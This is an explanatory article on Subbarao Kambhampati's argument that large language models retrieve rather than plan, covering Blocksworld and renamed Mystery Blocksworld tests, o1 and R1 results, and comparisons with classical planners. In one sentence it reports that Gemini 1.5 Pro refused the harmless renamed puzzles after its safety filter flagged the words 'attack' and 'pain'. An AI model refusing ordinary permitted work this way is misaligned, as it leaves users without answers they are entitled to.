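# Subbarao Kambhampati's disputes with claims of emergent reasoning and "sparks of AGI"

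## The claims he disputed and what counts as a plan

Subbarao Kambhampati is a computing professor at Arizona State University. He was once president of the main scholarly society in his field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He studies automated planning, in which programs work out which actions will achieve a goal. Since 2022 he has argued that large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict the next word or word fragment of a text, neither reason nor plan. He says that they reconstruct likely text from what they absorbed in training, and that people mistake the result for reasoning.

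Kambhampati was responding to several papers that reported reasoning in large language models. The three that matter most to the dispute made rather different claims.

### What the papers claimed

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that one sentence could make a model much better at multi-step problems. They put "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its working, and then fed the working back with a request for the final answer. The prompt was "zero-shot", meaning it held no worked examples. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K set. It did not improve on commonsense questions. Some of the other gains were smaller than they looked. In a puzzle about repeated coin flips, the score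 rose from 12.8% to 91.4%, but rewording the request for an answer raised the starting score to 53.8% without the added sentence. The arithmetic gains held up under the same check. Kojima and colleagues concluded that LLMs are "decent zero-shot reasoners" and suggested, more loosely, that simple prompts might draw out broad cognitive capabilities.

A month later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' performance. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then climbs. The paper applied the same definition to prompting techniques that help only large models, so it listed the step-by-step prompt of Kojima and colleagues as emergent at 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers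 inside a network).

This claim is about how performance changes with scale. Wei and colleagues said there were few compelling explanations for the jumps. They noted that a test that gives credit only for the final answer to a multi-step problem can make steady progress look sudden, but they thought this an incomplete explanation at best. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still asks whether an ability that grows smoothly under a finer measure should count as emergent.

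Kambhampati's group used the word "emergent" more loosely. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) applied it to capabilities not normally expected from a program that completes sequences of words. A failed planning test is evidence against emergence in that sense, but it is little evidence against emergence as Wei and colleagues defined it, because they named the tasks that models still failed as prime candidates for future emergence.

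The boldest title came in March 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about their experiments with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with the breadth of human ability.) Bubeck explained his reasons that month on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). He had at first suspected that GPT-4 was only matching patterns from the internet. Then he asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. He was sure nobody had ever posted a TikZ unicorn. The drawing was crude but had the defining parts of a unicorn, and he took this as a sign that the model had the concept. He also said that the usual benchmarks could no longer give conclusive evidence because GPT-4 might have seen all of them in training, a worry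 Kambhampati shares.

In the same interview Bubeck said that GPT-4 could not plan ahead. His example was changing one digit in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 so that the result changes in a given way. A person tries each digit in turn and works out the effect. GPT-4, he said, picks a digit more or less at random, fails, and then defends its wrong answer because that answer is now part of the text it is continuing. In a talk at MIT, according to the writer Cal Newport, he used an easier sum. Given 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92, GPT-4 had to change one number on the left to make 106. The total must rise by 14, or two sevens, so the 4 becomes a 6. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. It also failed to write a poem whose last line was the first line backwards, because it opened with a line that makes no sense in reverse.

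Ece Kamar, deputy director of Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, worked with GPT-4 before its release and also said on *AI Frontiers*, "It's not a planner yet." *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cites the paper by Bubeck and colleagues for failures in arithmetic, summarization and the writing of poems and stories, alongside the planning failures that Kambhampati's group found.

In 2023 nobody in this argument thought GPT-4 was good at looking ahead, but they disagreed about how much that mattered. In the MIT talk, as Newport quotes it, Bubeck said that anyone who cares about solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and reasoning about new things has to call GPT-4 intelligent. His list doesn't include planning, which Kambhampati considers a central case of reasoning. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati wrote that nothing in how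 LLMs are trained or used suggests they can do "any type of principled reasoning."

### What a plan is

Planning researchers describe the world as a state, which is a list of the facts that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. The goal is a set of facts that should be true at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds, with each action's preconditions true when it is taken.

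*Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses the simplest version, the classical planning problem, where every action has a fixed outcome. An action *a* can run in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it turns *s* into (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), where pre(*a*) is the set of facts the action requires, del(*a*) the facts it makes false, and add(*a*) the facts it makes true.

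The standard example is Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. When the hand is empty, it can pick up a clear block from the table or unstack one from another block. It can put a block it is holding on the table or stack it on any clear block.

Take three blocks. C is on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan reaches it:

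| Step | Action | What must be true first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C; A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | C is on the table and clear; hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table, B is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C and clear; hand is empty |
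| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table, A is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, B is on C |

No shorter plan exists. A and B must both move to reach their places, C must move to free A, and each move takes two actions, one to lift and one to set down.

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and the obvious approach of finishing one before starting the other fails whichever comes first. If the hand starts with A on B, it takes C off A, sets it on the table and stacks A on B, which takes four actions. But B still has to go onto C, so the hand must take apart the stack it has just built. If it starts with B on C, both blocks are already clear and two actions are enough. But C was still sitting on A, so A is now at the bottom of a three-block tower and cannot move until the hand removes the other two. Either route can still reach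 the goal after backtracking, but in ten actions rather than six. The six-action plan starts on the first part by freeing A, switches to the second by putting B on C, and then returns to the first to put A on B.

Gerald Sussman described this problem in the early 1970s to show a weakness of the planning programs of the day, which worked on one subgoal at a time. Modern planning programs solve it easily. In his tutorial slides *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) still used this "lowly 3-block stacking problem" as an example of one that LLMs seemed to fail.

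Checking a plan is mechanical. A validator is a program that starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions in turn, updates the list of facts after each action, and checks whether the final list includes the goal. Kambhampati's group used one called VAL. It needs no knowledge of what a block is, and a plan that looks sensible still fails if an action's preconditions aren't met or the goal isn't reached.

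Finding a plan is harder, because it means searching among possible sequences. A classical planner is a program that does this search, and the group's Blocksworld problems are tiny for such a program. Five blocks and a hand allow only 866 different states, and Valmeekam and colleagues report that a planner called Fast Downward took 0.149 seconds on average to find the best plan for a test problem.

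Because a single wrong step ruins the whole plan, scores on complete plans can rise sharply while the underlying skill improves slowly. A model that got each of six steps right 60% of the time, independently, would produce the whole sequence less than 5% of the time; at 90% per step, it would succeed about 53% of the time. Wei and colleagues raised the same doubt about emergence on multi-step problems. In 2022 Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues said they intended to add a measure of partial correctness.

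### Wedding plans

Kambhampati's case depends on separating two things that people call "planning." One is knowing what usually goes into a plan, including which actions exist, what they require, and what people did in similar cases. The other is assembling those pieces into a sequence that will work when executed. In his *Communications of the ACM* column, he grants that LLMs are often good at supplying the knowledge but denies that they can do the assembling.

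His stock example is a wedding plan. An LLM asked for one will produce a good checklist, with items such as a venue, a caterer and invitations. But the items depend on one another. The caterer needs a head count, which depends on replies to the invitations, and the invitations need a date, which depends on when the venue is free. A checklist can leave the couple to work out these dependencies and still look complete, because nobody runs it through a validator.

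He thinks that most published claims of planning by LLMs rest on this confusion. He examined several such papers closely and found that they either used tasks whose subgoals hardly interact or relied on a person who kept pointing out mistakes until the plan worked, in which case the person was doing the reasoning. In the fuller version of their 2023 paper, Valmeekam and colleagues add that many of these studies never gave the model a list of permitted actions, so human judges gave the benefit of the doubt to plausible plans that could not be executed. They acknowledge that the comparison with classical planners is a little uneven, since a planner is given its actions and only has to assemble them into a plan.

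The distinction is a good one, and Blocksworld cleanly tests the ability to assemble a plan. But Kambhampati wants the system to have worked out a plan that executes, not recalled something close to it, and he admits that this is hard to judge in a person, let alone a model. A validator can check only whether the plan executes, so a high score does not show that the model worked it out, though a low score counts against the model on either standard.

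### The GPT-3 tests of 2022

Kambhampati recalls in the column that in the summer of 2022, most claims about reasoning in LLMs were "still somewhat anecdotal." His group wanted something harder than the existing benchmarks, which Valmeekam and colleagues considered too shallow to support the claims people were making, including those of Kojima and colleagues. One of the puzzles Kojima and colleagues used involves actions, in that people swap objects and the model has to say who ends up with what. But the model is given the swaps and doesn't have to choose them.

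The group's software generated random Blocksworld problems and turned them into English. Each prompt contained the rules, a solved example and a new problem. The software then translated the model's answer back into formal notation, and a validator checked it. OpenAI's GPT-3 solved 3 of 500 problems. It solved 77.4% when the new problem was the example with its goal facts in a different order, so that copying the example's plan was enough. It solved none of the problems that required a new plan after an unexpected change.

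In a larger round of tests in February 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-3 solved 6 of 600 problems, BLOOM (an openly available model) 4 of 250, and text-davinci-002 41 of 600, or 6.8%. Neither OpenAI model solved any problem with five blocks. The group also gave 50 people one problem each, after a practice example and with a bonus for success, and 39 produced a valid plan.

The figure for text-davinci-002 bears most directly on Kojima and colleagues' work, because their headline results came from that model. But the prompts in these tests asked for a plan straight away, without the sentence about thinking step by step. The results show how far the models of 2022 were from planning, and they don't contradict any of Kojima and colleagues' arithmetic results.

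Despite their blunt title, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they did not claim that no LLM could ever plan. This caution was prudent, because GPT-4 solved about a third of the group's Blocksworld problems in 2023. Valmeekam (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, then called the performance of o1, an OpenAI model with extra training for reasoning, "a quantum improvement."

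## Approximate retrieval and the renamed-blocks test

GPT-4 did far better on Blocksworld than the models before it. Kambhampati thought this was because it was better at what he calls approximate retrieval, not because it could plan.

### What he means by retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) says a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word, using probabilities it learned in training, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. He calls LLMs "n-gram models on steroids." An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, and by his count the GPT-3.5 behind the original ChatGPT was roughly a 3001-gram model. Because such a model recombines what it learned, it can write things nobody wrote before, but it can also garble text that appeared many times in its training data.

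Approximate retrieval is therefore different from exact memorisation, and a critic can't refute the claim that a model is doing it by showing that an answer appears nowhere in the training text. It is also different from contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data. A model could piece together an answer from thousands of similar problems without having seen the test, or work out the answer despite having seen it. But contamination makes retrieval easier, and Kambhampati suspects both.

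Kambhampati's thought experiment, which first appeared in his Communications of the ACM column, uses the job-interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first applicants who heard it had to think, and the interviewer may have learned something about how they reasoned. Today a good answer mostly shows that the applicant studied a list of interview questions, though the answer can be word for word the same. An LLM has absorbed far more such lists than any applicant, since it doesn't have "a life on the side." To test reasoning, an interviewer would have to change the question so that preparation no longer helped.

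People often confuse this doubt with two others about emergence. One is that sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. Kambhampati's doubt would remain even if the jumps were real, because he is asking what produces the correct answers. The other is that large models have no new abilities and are just good at in-context learning, meaning that they pick up a task from examples in the prompt. His group's figures for GPT-4 don't fit that explanation well. Valmeekam and colleagues report that it solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems with a solved example in the prompt and 210 without one, so its performance didn't depend on the example.

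### The "AGI spark" thread

In a Twitter thread on 5 April 2023, Kambhampati (2023) told anyone afraid of GPT-4 going rogue to give it a simple planning problem, which would "snuff that 'AGI spark' well and good." He reported that accuracy on Blocksworld had risen from about 5% to about 30%, and asked whether GPT-4 reasoned better or whether his group's test problems, which were public on GitHub, had ended up in its training data.

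Kambhampati's student Karthik Valmeekam replaced the block-stacking terms in planning problems with unrelated words. GPT-4's accuracy fell to about 3%, while classical planners still scored 100%.

Kambhampati later described the line about a rogue GPT-4 as tongue-in-cheek. In the same footnote, he added that nothing in the group's studies showed GPT-4 could generate executable plans on its own. That wording is too strong, since about a third of GPT-4's plans for the ordinary problems executed and reached the goal.

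In September 2023, a new version of GPT-3.5 impressed people with its chess. Kambhampati posted that his students had tested whether it had also improved at planning and found that it hadn't. The result fits his theory, because the internet holds a huge number of written chess games. But a model with a real, narrow skill at chess would have produced the same result.

### The same problem under other names

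Renaming is an old trick in planning research. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, Drew McDermott introduced disguised domains to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs really could handle any domain. The group's version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules of Blocksworld and changes the vocabulary:

| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
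| Attack x | Province x, Planet x, Harmony | Pain x | Province x, Planet x, Harmony |
| Succumb x | Pain x | Province x, Planet x, Harmony | Pain x |
| Overcome x from y | Province y, Pain x | Harmony, Province x, x Craves y | Province y, Pain x |
| Feast x from y | x Craves y, Province x, Harmony | Pain x, Province y | x Craves y, Province x, Harmony |

Suppose that C craves A. Planet A, Planet B, Province B, Province C and Harmony are also true. The goal is that A craves B and B craves C.

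This is Sussman's three-block problem, and the solution is the same six actions as before: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B. "Craves" means "is on top of," "province" means "clear," "planet" means "on the table," "pain" means the hand is holding the object, and "harmony" means the hand is empty. These five translations make the problem easy again, but most readers will need to work it out on paper without them.

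The group called this version deceptive because the new words have meanings of their own. In a second version, the names are random strings of letters and digits. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) uses Mystery Blocksworld as a control for memorisation and likens it to the wug test, in which a child forms the plural of a made-up word.

### Results before the reasoning models

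The models of 2022 scored too low with the ordinary names for renaming to make much difference. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-3 solved only six of 600 problems with the ordinary names and none with the deceptive ones. GPT-4 did better with the ordinary names, and its score fell sharply with the others. With a solved example in the prompt, it produced 206 correct plans out of 600 with ordinary names, 26 with deceptive names and 12 with random ones. Without an example, the counts were 210, 1 and 0.

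By September 2024 Valmeekam had run the test on several more models. Newer models have since replaced all of them, and the figures are now a historical record of what LLMs could do before OpenAI's o1. Each number is out of 600 problems:

| Model | Ordinary names, no example | Deceptive names, no example | Deceptive names, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 | 8 |
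| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 26 |
| Llama 3 70B | 205 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53 | 0 | 0 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best of them on ordinary Blocksworld, dropped from 62.6% to 0.8% on the renamed version. Models had improved on the ordinary problems but almost not at all on the renamed ones, where GPT-4, the oldest model in the table, scored highest when given an example. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score because it refused to answer after its safety filter rated the problems' references to attacking and pain as possibly dangerous content.

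The group also gave GPT-4 a prompt that explained what each renamed fact and action meant in terms of blocks, suggested translating the problem into those terms, and asked for the answer in the problem's original vocabulary. Valmeekam reasoned that LLMs translate well and do much better on ordinary Blocksworld, so a model that combined the two skills should close most of the gap between the renamed and ordinary versions. With this prompt, GPT-4 solved 10% of the problems.

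### The argument, step by step

Kambhampati's case from these results has four steps:

1. A system that plans from the descriptions of the actions is indifferent to what they are called.
2. GPT-4 was not indifferent.
3. So GPT-4 was not planning from the descriptions.
4. So it was retrieving.

Renaming doesn't affect classical planners, but *PlanBench* (2022), which introduced the group's benchmark, applies the same standard to reasoning in general, saying it "should have been robust" to renaming. Human reasoning doesn't meet that standard. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and models logic problems with the same structure but different content. In one, the Wason task, a person sees four cards and has to pick the ones that would test a rule. People do much better when the rule is about who may drink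 alcohol than when it is about letters and numbers, and the models showed much the same pattern. In an earlier study that the paper cites, even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of the abstract versions right.

It would be odd to conclude that the mathematicians were retrieving. Ryan Greenblatt made a related point in a comment on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (eggsyntax, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong about whether LLMs can reason in general. He noted that the renamed problems would be much harder for people too. The group's human baseline of 78% doesn't test this, because those participants saw only ordinary Blocksworld. A human score on the renamed problems would show how much of GPT-4's drop in performance was due to difficulty.

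Kambhampati's side has a partial answer in the translation key. If the strange words had been GPT-4's only problem, the key should have solved it, as it would for most people. I would put more weight on this result than on the original drop, but the standard renamed prompt asked for only the actions, so a model that followed it had no room to write out a translation.

The wording of the renamed problems may also have contributed to the models' failures. eggsyntax called it needlessly ungrammatical and thought it plausible both that LLMs would do much better with natural English and that they wouldn't. Another commenter, Violet Hour, tested a blocks question that Kambhampati had given the New York Times as an example of LLM failure. The question asked for the three-block tower without moving C, which is impossible. Violet Hour found it hard to parse and rewrote it, and Claude 3 Opus answered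 the new version correctly. But eggsyntax got a correct answer from the same model with the original wording, so the rewrite may not have made the difference.

There is better evidence for Mystery Blocksworld, because Valmeekam and colleagues also posed the problems in PDDL, the formal notation that planning programs read. In PDDL, GPT-4 solved 106 of 600 problems with the ordinary names and 3 with the deceptive ones, a drop that bad English can't explain.

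GPT-4's sensitivity to names is therefore well established, but other LLMs were less sensitive. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model without extra training for reasoning, solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. The sample is small, and the problems were probably easier than those used by Kambhampati's group. The prompt also told the model to reason through the effects of its actions before answering. Still, Qwen produced valid plans for 16 problems whose vocabulary it could not have met in any text about blocks, so it must have made some use of the rules in the prompt.

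### Unreliable planning or retrieval?

If GPT-4 did plan, but badly, the renaming might have made each step less reliable, and the all-or-nothing scoring would have exaggerated the decline. For a six-step plan with independent steps, scores of 34% and 4% correspond to about 84% and 59% accuracy per step, which is a serious decline but not the loss of an ability. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* attributes a similar argument to the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who put such failures down to simple unreliability that better models would fix.

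Two of the group's findings count against this reading of GPT-4. *PlanBench* reports that GPT-4 did not consistently do better on problems with shorter solutions, as it should have if errors just piled up. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave credit for nearly correct plans by handing GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that repairs flawed drafts, and counting its search steps. On ordinary Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 steps when it started from GPT-4's draft and 15.8 when it started from nothing. On the renamed problems it needed 16.1 with GPT-4's draft, so the draft was no help, though it was better than a random one, which took 20.5.

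Other researchers blamed the prompts. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, called the pessimism premature. Their prompts contained examples of a search, including wrong turns, and had the model restate the position of the blocks at intervals. They reported that this beat the human baseline on ordinary Blocksworld. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, examples with random wrong turns did about as well (70%) as examples with human intuitions (71%). The model still had to carry out the search on new problems, though a sceptic can reply that the prompt supplied the method.

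There is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't planning from the descriptions on the renamed problems, but the further inference to retrieval is weaker. A model might have learned rules of thumb for stacking blocks that it applies correctly to new arrangements but can't apply when the terms are renamed. Kambhampati could call that approximate retrieval, but the term would then cover much of what people ordinarily call skill. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* describes a common pattern in such arguments, where critics concede that models do impressive things, find a failure in a toy setting, and infer that the impressive things are less than they seem.

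The most direct sign of retrieval comes from a model trained specifically on planning problems. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that the model scored 0% on renamed Blocksworld and tended to ignore the new description and answer with the original block actions. GPT-4 didn't fail this way. Valmeekam and colleagues say the LLMs they tested used only the actions listed in the prompt.

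Renaming also cannot separate retrieval from contamination. Changing the words would have hidden the familiar material whether GPT-4's training data included the group's published problems or just general text about stacking blocks. *The Refutability Gap* (2026) argues for reporting requirements that would let outsiders search a model's training set for material related to a claimed discovery, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for GPT-4.

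### What would have counted against him

Kambhampati's treatment of fine-tuning gives critics a fair reason to ask whether any success would have persuaded him. His group fine-tuned GPT-3 by training it further on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their solutions. It then solved 122 of the 600 test problems, compared with 6 before. Valmeekam and colleagues called this a limited effect. Kambhampati accepted that more examples might raise the score further, but said that fine-tuning only turns planning into retrieval from memory and so "doesn't prove that LLMs are able to plan."

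On that view, no score on the task could count against Kambhampati, because a fine-tuned model's failure counts as inability to plan and its success counts as retrieval. The same problem arises for anything else an LLM can do, since all of its abilities come from training of some kind.

He replies, in effect, that he never took correct answers as the test of reasoning. He grants that spotting patterns is valuable, in mathematics as elsewhere, but says it amounts to reasoning only if the system can establish from first principles that its guess is right. This position is coherent, but it leaves the problem of finding a test that a system could pass by planning but not by retrieval.

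The renaming test was a serious test that could have gone against Kambhampati. If GPT-4 had also scored about 30% on the renamed problems, he would have lost his main evidence. Valmeekam's prediction about the translation key could just as easily have proved wrong. Kambhampati noted in the April 2023 thread that later models would have access to the renamed problems too, so a sceptic could attribute their success to retrieval. Generating new random names for each round of tests rules out that explanation, and the group did this in 2024.

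By his own group's standard, a model that did equally well on ordinary problems and freshly renamed ones would therefore have been evidence against his position. In September 2024, o1 narrowed the gap between the two but did not close it. eggsyntax had considered the near-total failure on renamed problems some of the strongest evidence against general reasoning in LLMs. After o1, eggsyntax changed their mind substantially and complained of "goalpost-moving" in the group's paper on the model.

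## How the retrieval argument fared against reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write many tokens before they answer. Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview on PlanBench within a week, and it did well enough that the group stopped describing it as a retriever, at least for a while.

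### o1 on the group's own tests

| Test | Problems | o1-preview's score |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 600 | 52.8% |
| Blocksworld with random strings as names | 600 | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6% |
| Unsolvable Blocksworld problems recognised | 100 | 27% |

The random strings matter most for the retrieval argument, because Valmeekam generated them for this test. Earlier models had solved almost no problems of this kind, but o1 solved 224. Changing the names still lowered its score considerably, though part of the drop may be due to the prompt, which switched from English to PDDL at the same time.

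The larger problems needed plans of 20 to 40 steps, and most of the ones o1 solved needed fewer than 28. The group also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding a condition that contradicted the rest of the goal. o1 wrote a full but impossible plan for 54 of them and returned an empty plan for another 19. With random names, it recognised only 16% of the unsolvable problems and declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) then tested o1 on Logistics, a domain about delivering packages. o1 solved 94% of 200 problems with the ordinary names and 52% with new ones.

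Valmeekam, writing with Kambhampati and Kaya Stechly, called the earlier LLMs approximate retrievers and said o1 seemed "to have been trained to be an approximate reasoner." OpenAI had kept the design secret, but the group guessed that o1 combined a language model with something like AlphaGo, the Go program, with reasoning steps in place of moves. They considered it "fundamentally different in nature" from its predecessors. Their concession was limited to o1, which they thought might not be an LLM, and they still did not accept that LLMs could reason.

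The paper also reported that a hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, and that the group had spent almost $1,900 in under a week. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem at almost no cost, and its plans are guaranteed to be correct.

This shift is what eggsyntax called goalpost-moving. The follow-up post, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), revisited the three kinds of evidence that had seemed strongest against general reasoning (Blocksworld, scheduling tasks and ARC-AGI's visual puzzles) and found all three weaker. In it, eggsyntax raised the probability that the current architecture, with added tools, would eventually do original AI research from 65% to 80%, but conceded that o1 spends far more computation on each problem than earlier models did. In the comments, eggsyntax made a narrower claim, that o1 had refuted the best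 evidence that LLMs can't reason about new problems at all.

The complaint is partly fair. Cost and guarantees are good reasons to use a classical planner, but they have no bearing on whether o1 plans, since people also plan slowly, at some expense and without guarantees. The cost argument also soon weakened. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, solved 97% of the ordinary problems and 42.6% of the Mystery ones for $2.07 per hundred. The larger problems and the unsolvable ones, which o1 mostly failed to handle, were better tests because a system that plans should cope with both.

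### How a verifier gets into the weights

Kambhampati's explanation of the gain came from his proposal for using LLMs. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), his group argued that an LLM should suggest plans and external verifiers should accept them or send them back. If the verifier is sound, this arrangement, called LLM-Modulo, never outputs a bad plan, though it may output none. Valmeekam cites a score of 82% for LLM-Modulo with an ordinary LLM on a subset of the Blocksworld problems.

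Kambhampati and colleagues argue that reasoning models go through much the same loop in training. In the method DeepSeek published for R1, a language model made several attempts at each of a set of questions whose answers a verifier program could check. Each attempt consisted of intermediate tokens followed by a final answer, and the verifier scored only the final answer. Training then adjusted the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Over many rounds, the verifier's scores shaped the weights until the model could often produce a correct answer without the verifier. The group describes this as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval."

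The loop can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, because training can only reward correct answers that the model produces. If the model gets a question right 1% of the time, a hundred independent attempts have about a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer. An LLM trained to multiply numbers of one size soon fails on longer ones, so training has to extend its reach over many rounds. Kambhampati calls the length of work a model can manage its inference horizon.

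This convincingly explains how the models acquired their ability, and for R1 it matches the published method, but it doesn't show that the ability isn't reasoning. A pupil who practises long division against an answer key also internalises somebody else's checking, and can then divide. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves quote a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence means shifting the testing part of generate-and-test into the generating part, and by that standard the training made the models more intelligent.

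A reward for correct answers favours a shortcut just as much as a general procedure, so it is still unclear which of the two reasoning models learn. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), researchers at the Santa Fe Institute found reasoning models solving visual puzzles through "surface-level 'shortcuts.'" If a model uses a shortcut for planning, its accuracy should drop when the names change or the plans get much longer.

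Kambhampati has since taken back part of the 2024 concession. R1 has the same architecture as an ordinary LLM and generates tokens the same way, so the idea that reasoning models were a different kind of system lost much of its support. In 2025 Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether such models had moved beyond approximate retrieval. By July 2026 his working hypothesis, he told Quanta Magazine, was that they hadn't. He now placed approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching.

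This makes the retrieval argument harder to test. In 2023 it implied that a model would fail without familiar words. If a model can succeed without them and still count as retrieving, the argument's main remaining prediction is that the model will fail on problems much longer than those it trained on.

### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp ran the most thorough test of both predictions in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026). They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These are much harder than PlanBench's standard Blocksworld set, which stops at five blocks and 16 steps. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run past 1,000 steps.

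Each model received a task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. Three classical planners, two of them winners at the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the models again. The scores are out of 360:

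| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Renaming still hurt the performance of some of these models considerably. R1 solved 41% fewer tasks and GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, so Kambhampati's original test still exposes some reliance on names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's successes fell by less than 6%, so it could mostly do without the original names. They did reduce the computation it needed, since it generated many more intermediate tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

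The models could have passed the renaming test in another way. These domains are well known, and a model might see through the random strings, identify the puzzle and fall back on what it remembers about it. Corrêa and colleagues looked for this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's intermediate tokens. The model consistently identified four of the renamed domains and never identified the other four. Each row below is out of 45:

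| Domain | Identified when renamed? | Gemini, ordinary names | Gemini, random names | Best planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | Yes | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | Yes | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | Yes | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | No | 44 | 40 | 31 |
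| Miconic (running an elevator) | No | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | No | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | No | 45 | 44 | 38 |

The model's total fell from 104 tasks to 97 in the four domains it identified, and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. If identifying the domain had been raising the score, the unidentified domains should have had a much larger drop. Instead, both groups lost seven tasks, which was a smaller share of the total in the unidentified domains. Floortile had the worst drop of any domain, even though the model had identified it.

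The check isn't conclusive, because intermediate tokens may not record everything that influences an answer. The model could have used a resemblance it never mentioned. It also attempted each task only once, so the results contain some noise, as the rise in Transport suggests. But memory of the domain could explain the results only if it worked without familiar words and left no mention in the text, which is very different from the retrieval Kambhampati described in 2023.

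Gemini's win over the planners is less solid than the overall result suggests. Its lead of 11 tasks comes largely from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions, and it did much worse than the planners on Rovers. Someone who knew in advance which of the three planners to use for each domain would have solved 253 tasks.

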